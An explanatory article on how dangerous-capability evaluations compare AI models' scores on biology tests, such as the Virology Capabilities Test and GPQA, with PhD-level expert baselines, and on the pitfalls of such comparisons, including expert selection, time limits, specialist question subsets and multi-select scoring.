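# Comparing AI models with PhD-level experts in dangerous-capability evaluations

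## What an expert baseline is and why risk evaluations use one

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help people cause severe harm, or could cause it on its own. AI companies and outside evaluators run these tests especially in biology, and they often judge the result by comparing the model's score with that of human specialists, usually people with a PhD in the subject or equivalent experience. The specialists' score is the expert baseline.

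Evaluators compare a model's score with an expert baseline because a percentage depends on both the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and a second score on the same questions helps to separate the two. In November 2025, for example, the AI company xAI tested its model Grok 4.1 on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written problems about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The model answered 61% of them correctly, but that number alone doesn't show how dangerous it is. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives the virologists' score on this test as 22%. On a quiz of hazardous biological knowledge, 61% was the human score, and Grok reached 87%. On a third test, of reading the figures in biology papers, Grok scored 34%, which is higher than the virologists' 22% on the first test but far below the 77% that people scored on this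 one.

The experts' score of 22% is well above guessing because the test is multi-select. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes this format for both models and experts. Each item lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker earns the point only by marking every correct statement and no other. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would, on average, get a four-statement item right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement item once in 1,024. In a single-select exam with one correct option out of four, 22% would be slightly below guessing.

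Even a wide lead over experts does not establish that a model is dangerous. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025), xAI called the earlier model's lead on the same test "superhuman performance", but added that a high score indicates greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk".

### How test results lead to safeguards

The risk a model poses depends partly on who is using it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno pictures each would-be attacker on a ladder whose rungs include money, materials, laboratory access and training. Some rungs are already in place, and the ones a model can add differ for a novice, a trained expert and a state weapons programme. The same model skill can therefore mean very different levels of risk, so an evaluation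 has to measure what the model adds to what a particular kind of person could already do.

Companies have written this idea into safety frameworks, which are published policies that set stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the principle as if-then commitments, meaning that if a model passes a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model.

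OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the High level when it gives meaningful help in creating a known threat to a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model reaches the Critical level when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has two similar thresholds. The first covers models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who want to make weapons of a known kind. The second covers models that can replace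 "scarce human expertise", so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

These thresholds refer to novices and experts because the skill required has long limited who could do this kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues call specialized expertise and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. A model could weaken that barrier by giving novices expertise they lack, and it could also help experts do things beyond their own knowledge.

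Neither company defines its biological thresholds as a test score, however. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed one. Evaluators have to translate a phrase like "significantly help" a science graduate into a percentage on a test, and they often use an expert baseline to do so. If a lack of expertise has kept most people from making biological weapons, a model that answers like an expert deserves further scrutiny.

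### Ruling out and ruling in

Human experts are a more stable baseline than other models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for these evaluations, that the best model is soon out of date, whereas human performance stays much the same. They also explain that a baseline can inform a safety decision by helping to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability (ruling it out) or has it (ruling it in).

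In one hypothetical example, a developer gives a model a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. Picking options from a list is probably much easier than helping with a real experiment, so a model that cannot do the first is unlikely to manage the second. The developer would treat a score above 60% as only minor evidence of expert-level skill and continue testing, because a model can pass the easy test and still fail at the harder task. Showing that the model has the capability would require a test about as demanding as the real work.

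*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, interprets the biology tests that companies publish in the same way. It treats a poor score as a good sign but calls a good score "highly ambiguous".

The invented example uses a novice's performance as the threshold. A model is more likely to fall short of an expert threshold, but falling short is less reassuring, because a model slightly worse than virologists at virology may still know far more than the person it is helping. A score far below the experts' is more reassuring, provided that the evaluators were careful about elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, tools, number of attempts and amount of computing that bring out a model's best performance.

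Such low scores have become rare. On most of the public biology tests that Ho and Berg tracked, models scored below the human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI tested 13 open models, including its own, on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge about pathogens of biosecurity concern. The weakest model scored 48.3%, compared with an expert score of 31%.

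With models ahead of the baseline, companies now say that they cannot rule a capability out. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections and called the step precautionary. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. Each company acted because its evidence was no longer reassuring, and neither claimed to have proved the danger.

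### From the experts to a conclusion about risk

Comparisons between AI models and PhD-level experts are recent. GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was released in 2023 with scores from specialists in each field and from skilled non-specialists who could search the web. It was designed for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems on questions the supervisors cannot answer themselves. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, brought the comparison into risk testing by comparing large language models' answers to chemistry and biology questions with those of PhD-trained scientists.

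In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and found that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support the frequent claim that a model is "super-human".

Following one baseline from start to finish shows where such a claim can go wrong. A conclusion about risk depends on the people tested, the items (the questions or tasks), the conditions, the scoring, the model's own run and the comparison of results. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological design work at the computer, recruited biologists with a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or with equivalent industry experience, and checked their résumés. The items were whole tasks, including DNA design problems. Each person had up to five hours per task, received $200 for each one finished, and was not allowed to use AI. To enforce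 that rule, *ABC-Bench* used screenshots and compared submissions with AI-generated answers. It then averaged the human scores into a single mean.

They ran every model ten times on each task and calculated its refusal-corrected score, which is its accuracy on the attempts it did not refuse. They then compared that score with the experts' mean.

Comparing a model with experts does not settle how much risk it poses. Reflection AI's model, Beam, scored 61% on the pathogen test, nearly double the expert figure. The company nevertheless rated its biological risk as Limited, which means the model does not materially change the threat relative to comparable open models. A company that considers what a model adds to those already available can be less concerned by a score that would alarm a company considering only whether the model outperforms experts.

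### Uninterpretable baselines and the direction of a mismatch

A fault in any of the earlier steps can spoil the comparison. An expert baseline is uninterpretable if nobody can treat the gap between it and the model's score as a difference in ability, either because the evaluators measured the two differently or because they did not report their method. Even one undefined word in the report can cause the second problem. McCaslin and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly make sense of a claim about "experts" if the evaluators do not specify what those people were expert in.

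Evaluators can't test experts and models under identical conditions, because models read faster than people and don't get tired. Nearly every comparison will therefore contain some mismatch, a difference in how the evaluators tested or scored the two sides. It is useful to know which side a mismatch favours, but sometimes nobody can tell. For example, evaluators may correct for refusals by leaving out the tasks a model refused. This makes the model look stronger than it is if it would have failed most of those tasks, and weaker if it could have done them.

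An imperfect baseline can still support a one-sided conclusion when it is clear which side the comparison favors. Zhang and colleagues report that experts taking the virology and pathogen tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Reflection AI gave its models a single turn per question, with no tools or worked examples. The experts had more help but still scored lower, with 31% on the pathogen test against Beam's 61%.

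Let M be the model's score, E the experts' score with their extra help, and E₀ the score they would have had without it. As long as internet access does not make experts worse, E₀ ≤ E, so M − E₀ ≥ M − E. The model's lead over unaided experts would therefore be at least the measured 30 points. The specialist subsets should also have raised the human score, and so narrowed the gap, because each expert answered only questions from a part of the test matched to their own field, while the models had to answer everything.

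If a mismatch instead favours the side in front, it inflates that side's lead. If Beam had searched the web while the experts worked from memory, its lead under equal conditions would be at most 30 points, and it might have no lead at all.

The floor holds only to the extent that the mismatches favour the experts, which is uncertain. Half an hour is short for a problem that a working virologist might consider for a day. xAI cautions that the human baselines it took from earlier studies probably understate the performance of experts with experience in a question's particular domain. Ho and Berg quote the makers of the virology test as saying that the virologists answered questions in their own sub-areas. This weakens xAI's point but doesn't refute it, because a sub-area can still be much wider than one person's daily work. It is safe to conclude only that the models beat these experts when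 the experts had internet access and a limit of half an hour per question. The 31% figure doesn't show whether the models would beat the same people if they had a day and a colleague to consult.

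## Who the experts are and how they are tested

Evaluators use "PhD-level" for people with quite different training, some of whom are still students. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems. "PhD scientists" wrote its research questions, and OpenAI defines the phrase to include doctoral candidates as well as postdoctoral researchers and professors. In the same announcement, OpenAI says that all of these people have a relevant PhD, which doctoral candidates have not yet earned. The error doesn't affect any human score, because these people wrote questions and did not take the test.

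Other experts have no doctorate and aren't working towards one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on chemistry and biology questions about general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the human scores come from PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Policy specialists may know a lot about pathogens but little about bench work, so they probably lower the human average on the laboratory questions. The report's chart caption gives the biology baseline as 38%, but the main text gives an average of 40–50% for biology PhD holders. The gap could arise because the lower figure covers the mixed group and the higher one only people with doctorates, or it may just be an editing mistake. A model that scored 39% would beat the experts on the first figure but not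 the second. The discrepancy doesn't change whether the best models beat the experts, since AISI reports that they exceed its expert baseline by up to 60%.

A doctorate is also a broad qualification, because a PhD in biology can be in plant ecology. *ABC-Bench* narrowed the field to molecular biology, computational biology and similar subjects. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, narrows it further in its virology test by asking people about methods they consider their own strengths. SecureBio says its World Class Biology test covers knowledge that only a handful of leading experts have.

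The group an evaluator needs depends on the claim. OpenAI's High level concerns novices, so the natural comparison is an ordinary trained practitioner, whose help a novice would otherwise need. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns replacing perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and doctoral students can't stand in for them. If students generally score lower than specialists, testing against students can help rule a capability out, because a model that falls short of the students also falls short of the specialists. But a model that beats the students may still be well behind the specialists, so the comparison can make it look more expert than it is.

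### BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA

The difference between students and fully trained scientists came up in a late 2024 exchange about two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test built from laboratory procedures with errors added or details removed. PhD-level scientists with access to Google scored about 79% on it, while human experts scored about 38% on BioLP-bench, which covers similar material.

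BioLP-bench's creator worried that tests of much the same skill gave such inconsistent results for models. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA, but 7.1% and 17% on BioLP-bench. Luca Righetti, who had written a critique of OpenAI's biology tests, replied by comparing model scores with human ones. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA and 36% on BioLP-bench, within two points of the experts on both. Perhaps BioLP-bench was just twice as hard. Righetti would have found the results more inconsistent if the model had matched the experts on only one of the tests.

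This is a sensible use of an expert baseline, but it works only if the two groups of experts are about equally good. In the same reply, Righetti questioned whether they were and asked how much time each group had. BioLP-bench's author shared the doubt about the experts, having used graduate students because there was no money for anyone more senior. If PhD scientists would have scored 50% on BioLP-bench, o1-preview's 36% would put it well behind them. It would then match scientists on one test but not the other, which is the pattern Righetti would have found inconsistent.

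Differences in the human scores also don't explain the older models' results. Claude reached about three-fifths of the experts' score on ProtocolQA and less than one-fifth of it on BioLP-bench. Part of that difference comes from guessing, which earns about 20% on ProtocolQA and so raises a weak model's score there. But GPT-4o more than doubled Claude's score on BioLP-bench and only slightly exceeded it on ProtocolQA. Changing the human baseline wouldn't affect that comparison, because both models are measured against the same baseline on each test.

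### Recruitment and self-selection

Two groups of experts with identical degrees can score differently because of how evaluators recruited them. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes recruiting virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where people were more enthusiastic because such a project is hard to explain in a cold email. Most people who attend a research conference are active in the field, which should raise the score. But those who agree to spend hours on test questions must have the time, and the most sought-after specialists often don't, which should lower it. It is unclear which effect is larger.

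The expert average also depends on how participants are screened. *ABC-Bench* checked résumés, whereas SecureBio matched people to questions by their self-declared expertise. A virologist who overrates their command of a method will receive questions that are too hard and lower the average, which favours the model. Discarding the weakest scorers afterwards would raise the average. Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing between keeping and discarding weak scorers by plotting the average of everyone in a group alongside the average of its higher-scoring half.

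GPQA is a rare case in which two groups of experts answered the same questions. The full test has 448 questions with four options each. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the original experts, who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant fields, scored 65%. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, after spending an average of more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access. An adjusted expert score of 74% also circulates, but sources differ on the adjustment. *Sanity Checks* describes it as leaving out questions that the experts found flawed in retrospect, while LabIndex, an online index of AI benchmarks, describes it as discounting clear mistakes that came to light in retrospect. The difference matters because evaluators can drop a flawed question for the model as well, but they don't normally let a model take back a mistake after seeing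 the solution.

Model developers now mostly report scores on Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. GPQA included a question in Diamond if both expert validators answered it correctly and most non-experts did not. The actual rule was probably looser, because LabIndex gives the original experts' score on Diamond as 81.3%, and two validators who answered every question correctly would have scored 100%.

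In September 2024 OpenAI recruited a new group of experts, all with PhDs, to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI's model o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question, higher than the new group but lower than the original experts' 81.3%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on these questions, but said this did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects.

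The drop of nearly 12 points could come from how the questions were chosen, even if the scientists OpenAI recruited were just as good. If test-makers keep the questions that certain people answered correctly, they also keep those people's lucky guesses, which raises their average score on the remaining questions. New test-takers don't get this boost, so OpenAI's figure is probably the fairer estimate of how PhD holders do on Diamond, although less time or effort may also have lowered it.

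The exact figure people quote for expert performance on GPQA is 69.7%. A scientist's blog post, *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), points out that this number isn't in the GPQA preprint, because OpenAI produced it ten months later. The blogger also objects to calling a model superhuman for beating it, because a biologist can't be expected to do well on physics. The blogger estimates that experts scored about 55% outside their own science, assuming that each answered equal shares of all three sciences and made no mistakes in their own.

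That assumption doesn't fit the rest of the data. Non-experts scored 34% on GPQA even with web access, and someone who scored 100% in one science and 34% in the other two would average (100 + 34 + 34) / 3 = 56%. OpenAI's experts scored 69.7%, so they probably answered mostly within their own fields, as the original experts had. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of FrontierScience makes the baseline's history even less clear, because it sets "the expert baseline of 70%" beside the 39% that GPT-4 scored when GPQA came out in November 2023, as if both numbers dated from then.

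### The Virology Capabilities Test from start to finish

SecureBio wanted to measure practical knowledge that virologists pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down. To write the questions, it recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience. A second-year doctoral student could qualify, although the average was just under six years. Sixty-eight of the virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work.

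Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

SecureBio measured the human score by giving each expert virologist a set of questions tailored to their declared areas of expertise. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the virologists had seen their questions before. This rule is important because the field is so small that the question writers and test-takers are largely the same people. The virologists had at most 30 minutes per question, could not get help from language models or colleagues, and averaged 22.1%.

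OpenAI's o3, the leading model when SecureBio published the test, scored 43.8% on all 322 questions. It outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. In April 2026 SecureBio ran the test on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and did better than every expert.

The sample is meant to represent working virologists in their own specialties. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's Bryce Cai calls this their "narrow area of expertise", though how narrow it is depends on what each person declared.

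The virologists who set the human score could not consult colleagues, although SecureBio's account of the test presents such consultation as the experience the test simulates. In that account, a virologist recalls that troubleshooting during a PhD often meant showing pictures of cells or gels to several colleagues, some of whom had worked on variations of one technique for up to twenty years. The models had something closer to this help, because their training data contain the advice of many specialists, and SecureBio itself compares them to "conversations with hundreds of specialists". Virologists therefore scored 22.1% working alone. A laboratory group would almost certainly do better, and a state weapons programme would have such a group.

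### Time, tools, pay and effort

The half-hour limit probably lowers the experts' score as well, which again favours the model, though by an unknown amount. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave novices up to an hour and a half per question on the same virology test, at least three times as long as the experts had. Novices without AI still scored only 5.1%, and across the whole study this group's scores hardly changed over time. More time is of little use to people who don't know what to look for, but an expert who half-remembers the right paper could well gain from another hour.

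The difference in time affects one of the study's best-known results, that novices with language models outscored experts on the virology test by 27.7% to 22.2%. Besides having the models, the novices had an hour and a half, which was longer than the experts had. The 5.5-point lead is small enough that the experts might have closed it with the same amount of time.

Web access raises the experts' score, which gives them an advantage when the model has to work from memory. That advantage could be very large on a test of facts. However, SecureBio removed questions that a non-expert could answer by searching, and GPQA also tried to include only questions that no search would answer. Non-experts on GPQA scored only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. Experts can make better use of what they find, so they may gain more than nine points, but web access is unlikely to add dozens of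 points on tests like these.

Access to specialist software can matter more than access to the web. Cloning Scenarios, a test of planning multi-step work with DNA, comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that applies AI to biology. FutureHouse reports that human experts need dedicated software for these problems, take between 10 minutes and an hour on each, and get about 60% of them right. OpenAI ran the test on o1-preview without such software, which favours the experts. In a pilot study soon afterwards, the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software and saw "no clear effect" on this test. A tool helps only a test-taker who can use it well, and biologists have had years of practice with theirs, so giving both sides the tools does not make the conditions equal.

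Unlike models, people also get bored, and FutureHouse thinks its experts would have scored higher on Cloning Scenarios if they had tried harder. Low effort lowers the human score and favours the model, so evaluators have a reason to pay for good work, but the form of payment affects how people behave. *ABC-Bench* offered $200 per finished task, which discourages people from giving up but gives them no reason to check their answers. A bonus for correct answers would reward checking, but it would also reward anyone who secretly asked a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the novices who did the written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for performance, and argue that these novices therefore had little reason to cheat, though by the same reasoning they also had little reason to work hard.

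The ban on AI help is there so that the human score measures what people can do without AI. If people break it, their score moves towards the model's, which makes a stronger model's lead look smaller than it is. The ban has become harder to enforce because ordinary search now includes AI. Zhang and colleagues had the novices in their no-AI group use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI-written overviews. They also logged every use of a language model on the study's platform, but concede that someone could have used one elsewhere.

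### Experts who now work with AI

When SecureBio built its virology test, banning AI did not deprive the experts of a tool they used at work. SecureBio later asked some of them whether a language model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model at work. By January 2026, some scientists were. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) describes a "small but consequential" group of researchers, from doctoral candidates to faculty, who use ChatGPT for advanced mathematics, engineering simulation and other difficult work. Testing experts without AI is therefore becoming somewhat artificial.

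For thresholds about novices, the score of experts working without AI is still the right baseline, because it measures the expertise that novices lack. Experts with a chatbot would be a poor replacement because they could score well by copying its answers, and the model would then be compared partly with itself. The baseline would also rise as models improved, so a model could keep scoring below "expert level" long after it had become dangerous in a novice's hands.

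For thresholds about what a model adds to experts, such as OpenAI's Critical level, evaluators have to compare experts who have the model with experts who have whatever they would otherwise use, which in 2026 includes earlier models. An expert's unaided score doesn't show how much the model helps. A model can outscore a virologist and still be unable to solve the problem the virologist is stuck on. It can also score lower overall and be very useful if it knows things the virologist doesn't.

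Cai expects that evaluations beyond human expert performance will need a new set of tools. Evaluators have already begun to change how they use experts, who now examine models as well as compete with them. Three SecureBio scientists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They found that the model withheld practical detail, which probably limits its value to novices, but that it might still help experienced people choose a research direction or identify the step most likely to delay a project. An expert baseline on a multi-select test could not have shown this difference between the model's value to novices and to experienced people.

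According to OpenAI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested more directly whether GPT-5.5 could give technical assistance to biology experts, using hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. CAISI found no sign of a broad increase in dangerous biological capability over a version of GPT-5 that does not refuse requests. GPT-5.5 therefore apparently offered experts little more than GPT-5 had, even though it outscored every virologist on SecureBio's test. The two results are compatible because CAISI measured only what GPT-5.5 added, and GPT-5 may already have helped experts considerably.

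## When models and experts answer different questions

GPT-5.5's score on SecureBio's virology test covers all 322 questions, while each virologist answered only a selection from their own areas. Evaluators often divide questions this way because most specialists have neither the time to take a whole test nor the knowledge to answer all of it well. The model's and the experts' percentages are then based on different sets of questions. Even when the questions are the same, the formats can differ, for example if the model picks one correct option from a list while the experts have to mark every correct statement. Either mismatch can make a model look better than the experts when it is worse.

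### Specialist subsets

Suppose a test has 60 easy items and 40 hard ones. A model gets 70% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right, for a total of 42 + 12 = 54 out of 100. The experts do better on both kinds, with 80% and 35%. But the evaluators give them all 40 hard items and only 10 of the easy ones, because those are the items that match the experts' fields. The experts get 8 + 14 = 22 out of 50 right, or 44%. Based on the two totals, the model appears to be 10 points ahead.

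| | Easy items | Hard items | All 100 items | The experts' 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 30% | 54% | 38% |
| Experts | 80% | 35% | 62% | 44% |

On the questions the experts answered, the model scores 38%, six points below the experts. On the full test, the experts would have scored 62%, eight points above the model. The model's apparent 10-point lead combines a 16-point advantage from easier questions (54 − 38) with a 6-point deficit on the same questions (38 − 44). Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and readers can't detect it if they see only the 54% and 44% scores.

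Experts score higher on specialist subsets because they know their own field best, which by itself would make the model's published lead smaller than its true lead. But the questions in an expert's subset may also, by chance, be harder than average for everyone, including the model, as in the invented example. That lowers the experts' scores, so the published lead reflects both effects.

The difficulty effect arises only if the experts as a group answer some kinds of item more often than others. If every item receives the same number of expert answers, their combined answers have the same mix of easy and hard items as the full test. Evaluators can correct for uneven coverage by calculating the experts' accuracy on each item and averaging over all items. In the example, this gives 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 35% = 62%, the score the experts would have had on the full test. The correction needs at least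 a few expert answers to every item, and outsiders can check it only if the evaluators publish how many experts answered each one.

### Scoring the model on each expert's items

A more direct remedy is to score the model separately on the items that each expert answered. If expert j got a share Eⱼ of their items right and the model got a share Mⱼ of the same items right, the comparison uses the difference Dⱼ = Mⱼ − Eⱼ. A hard set of items lowers both scores, so it no longer favours either side. In the example, the average difference would be 38 − 44 = −6 points, so the experts correctly come out ahead.

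SecureBio made this comparison for its virology test and found that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists. It reports that two models with lower overall scores also beat most of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81% of the virologists, and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and beat 75%. These results can't be due to the virologists getting more hard questions by chance. Familiarity still favours the virologists, so the reply about specialist subsets fully applies here.

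Matched scoring is noisy when each expert answers few items. An expert who would get 22% right in the long run could easily get one or four right out of ten, because the standard error on ten questions is about 13 percentage points. The text of SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment puts the model ahead of every expert on World Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge, but a chart caption notes one exception, a person who answered only two questions. That person could score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so comparing their score with the model's gives only weak evidence about which is better. Averaging the differences over many experts reduces the noise, provided that the evaluators give less weight to people who answered very few questions.

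### Single-select and multi-select scores

A guesser has a 1/k chance of being right on a single-select item with k options and a 1/2ⁿ chance on a multi-select item with n statements. With five options or statements, the chance is 20% for single-select and about 3% for multi-select.

Reflection AI scored Beam on three biology tests by the usual all-or-nothing rule for multi-select items. A test-taker who judges nine of an item's ten statements correctly gets no credit for it, so people with fairly good knowledge can get low scores. If errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get about 24% (0.75⁵) of five-statement items fully right, 32% of four-statement items, and 6% of ten-statement items. Under the same assumption, an expert score of 22% corresponds to judging 74% of statements correctly if every item has five statements, 68% if every item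 has four, and 86% if every item has ten.

The virologists could therefore have scored 22% while being right about three statements in four. The scoring rule is strict because one wrong belief about a protocol can ruin an experiment, but it may make the virologists' knowledge look much worse than it is.

But the errors are probably not independent. A virologist who misreads a scenario is likely to misjudge several statements about it. In an extreme case, an expert might fully understand 19.5% of five-statement items and guess at random on the rest. That expert would also score 22%, but would judge only 60% of statements correctly. So an expert with patchy knowledge of every topic can get the same score as one who knows a fifth of the topics completely, though they would be useful to a novice in different ways. Evaluators could distinguish the two by also publishing the share of statements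 judged correctly.

All-or-nothing scoring also changes the size of a lead. Beam scored 52% on the text questions of the virology test, compared with 21.1% for the experts. If each item has five statements and errors are independent, these scores correspond to judging 88% and 73% of statements correctly, so a 31-point lead on items becomes a 15-point lead on statements. Both figures are legitimate, but the first overstates how much more virology the model knows.

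The distortion is much larger if the two sides use different formats. Suppose the person who judges statements correctly 75% of the time sees five options, exactly one of which is true. If they choose at random among the options that seem true to them, or among all five if none does, they will be right about 47% of the time, roughly double their multi-select score of 24%. A real test-taker can choose the option that looks best and would probably do better still. If a model with exactly this person's skill took the single-select version and the person took the multi-select one, the model would appear to lead by 23 points.

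### Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3

This mismatch appears in a chart that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made to help readers interpret a company's results. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the published safety reports for three models. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. Readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level.

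Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with expert scores from other publications. In the new version, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperforms human experts on three of the six tests and is plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. According to their caption, the human scores on the virology test come from the harder multi-select version and Gemini's from the single-select version. Gemini had also taken an early variant of the test with slightly different questions.

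The difference between the two virology bars therefore has no clear meaning, although the mismatch favours the model. SecureBio's own results compare the two in the same multi-select format, in which Gemini scored 37.6% and the virologists 22.1%. The redrawn chart correctly shows Gemini ahead, but only SecureBio's results give a meaningful measure of its lead.

The test format can also hide a difference between models. In its report on o3, OpenAI used the single-select version of the virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommended the multi-select format only after OpenAI had published that report. When SecureBio tested both models in the multi-select format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Someone who saw only the single-select results would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped gaining on virologists.

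Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format could saturate at 59%, meaning that it stops separating stronger models from weaker ones at that score. A test can saturate far below 100% if many of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have mistakes in the answer key. But the format alone probably doesn't explain the tie. If o1 and o3 behaved like the imaginary test-taker with five statements, their multi-select scores would translate into single-select scores of about 57% and 64%, still a visible gap. The early question set and differences in how OpenAI and SecureBio ran the models may have contributed. Chance may have too, since a score near 59% on about 300 questions has a standard error of almost three points.

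OpenAI was more open about another change of format. Reed and colleagues credit the o3 report with explaining very clearly that OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA, which tests for errors in laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended. The 79% that PhD scientists scored on the original is no longer a suitable baseline, because they could eliminate options and guess, while a model taking the open-ended version has to find the error unprompted. Evaluators have to test experts on the new version too before comparing models with them.

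### The Beam report

By the time Reflection AI published its report on Beam in November 2026, it could take both its tests and its expert figures from SecureBio. On the three multi-select tests, the model and the experts had the same format but mostly not the same set of questions.

| Test | Beam's score | What Beam answered | Expert figure | What the expert figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
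| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | All 200 questions | 33% | A score above the median of experts on matched subsets |
| Virology Capabilities Test, second version | 52% | The 107 text-only questions | 21.1% | Experts' accuracy on text-only questions |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | All 100 questions | 31% | A score above the median of experts on tailored subsets |
| World Class Biology | 37.9% | All 96 questions | 14% | A score above the mean of PhD-level biologists |

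Reflection AI notes that the experts answered only subsets of the molecular biology and pathogen tests, matched to their expertise. It still subtracts their scores from Beam's scores on the full tests and reports leads of 15.5 and 30 points. Scoring Beam on the same questions each expert answered would show how much of each lead comes from the mix of questions, but to do this Reflection AI would need SecureBio's records of which expert answered what.

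GPT-5.5's results give some idea of what matched scoring would find. It scored 64.7% on the pathogen test, and SecureBio found that it outperformed every expert who had taken that test. Beam scored nearly as high, at 61%, so its lead over the typical expert is very unlikely to be due only to the mix of questions. The molecular biology result is less certain. GPT-5.5 beat every expert there too, but its score of 56.2% was nearly eight points above Beam's. Beam's lead of 15.5 points is also about the same size as the gap in the invented example, where easier questions alone added 16 points.

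Test-takers write free-form answers to World Class Biology's questions, and graders check them against a list of required content and relevant errors. Reflection AI had three language models grade Beam's answers by majority vote. If the graders of the biologists' answers were stricter or more lenient than these models, part of the 24-point gap would come from the grading.

An answer format can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to biology. On the three multi-select tests, Reflection AI's software gave models an answer template containing a dollar sign, and some models copied the sign into their replies. The software treated these clear answers as missing until Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring. A human who made the same mistake on paper would be very unlikely to lose the point.

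### Three figures for one baseline

The virologists' score on SecureBio's test has been reported as 22.1%, 21.6% and 21.1%. The first is the average SecureBio published with the test in 2025, which covers questions with and without images. The second comes from a chart of models' scores on the same full test in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Reflection AI used the third, which covers only questions without images.

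Leaving out the image questions probably accounts for some of the difference between 22.1% and 21.1%. The change from 22.1% to 21.6% is harder to explain. The text of the 2026 report refers to "median human expert baselines", but the 2025 figure is an average, and the median and average of the same scores can easily differ by half a point. SecureBio may also have dropped or corrected questions and rescored the old answers.

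The test has also changed. The second version, which SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts, has 279 questions, down from 322. But the number of text-only questions rose from 101 to 107, so at least six of them must be new or have lost an image. An expert score on the new text-only set is a proper baseline only if virologists answered those questions too.

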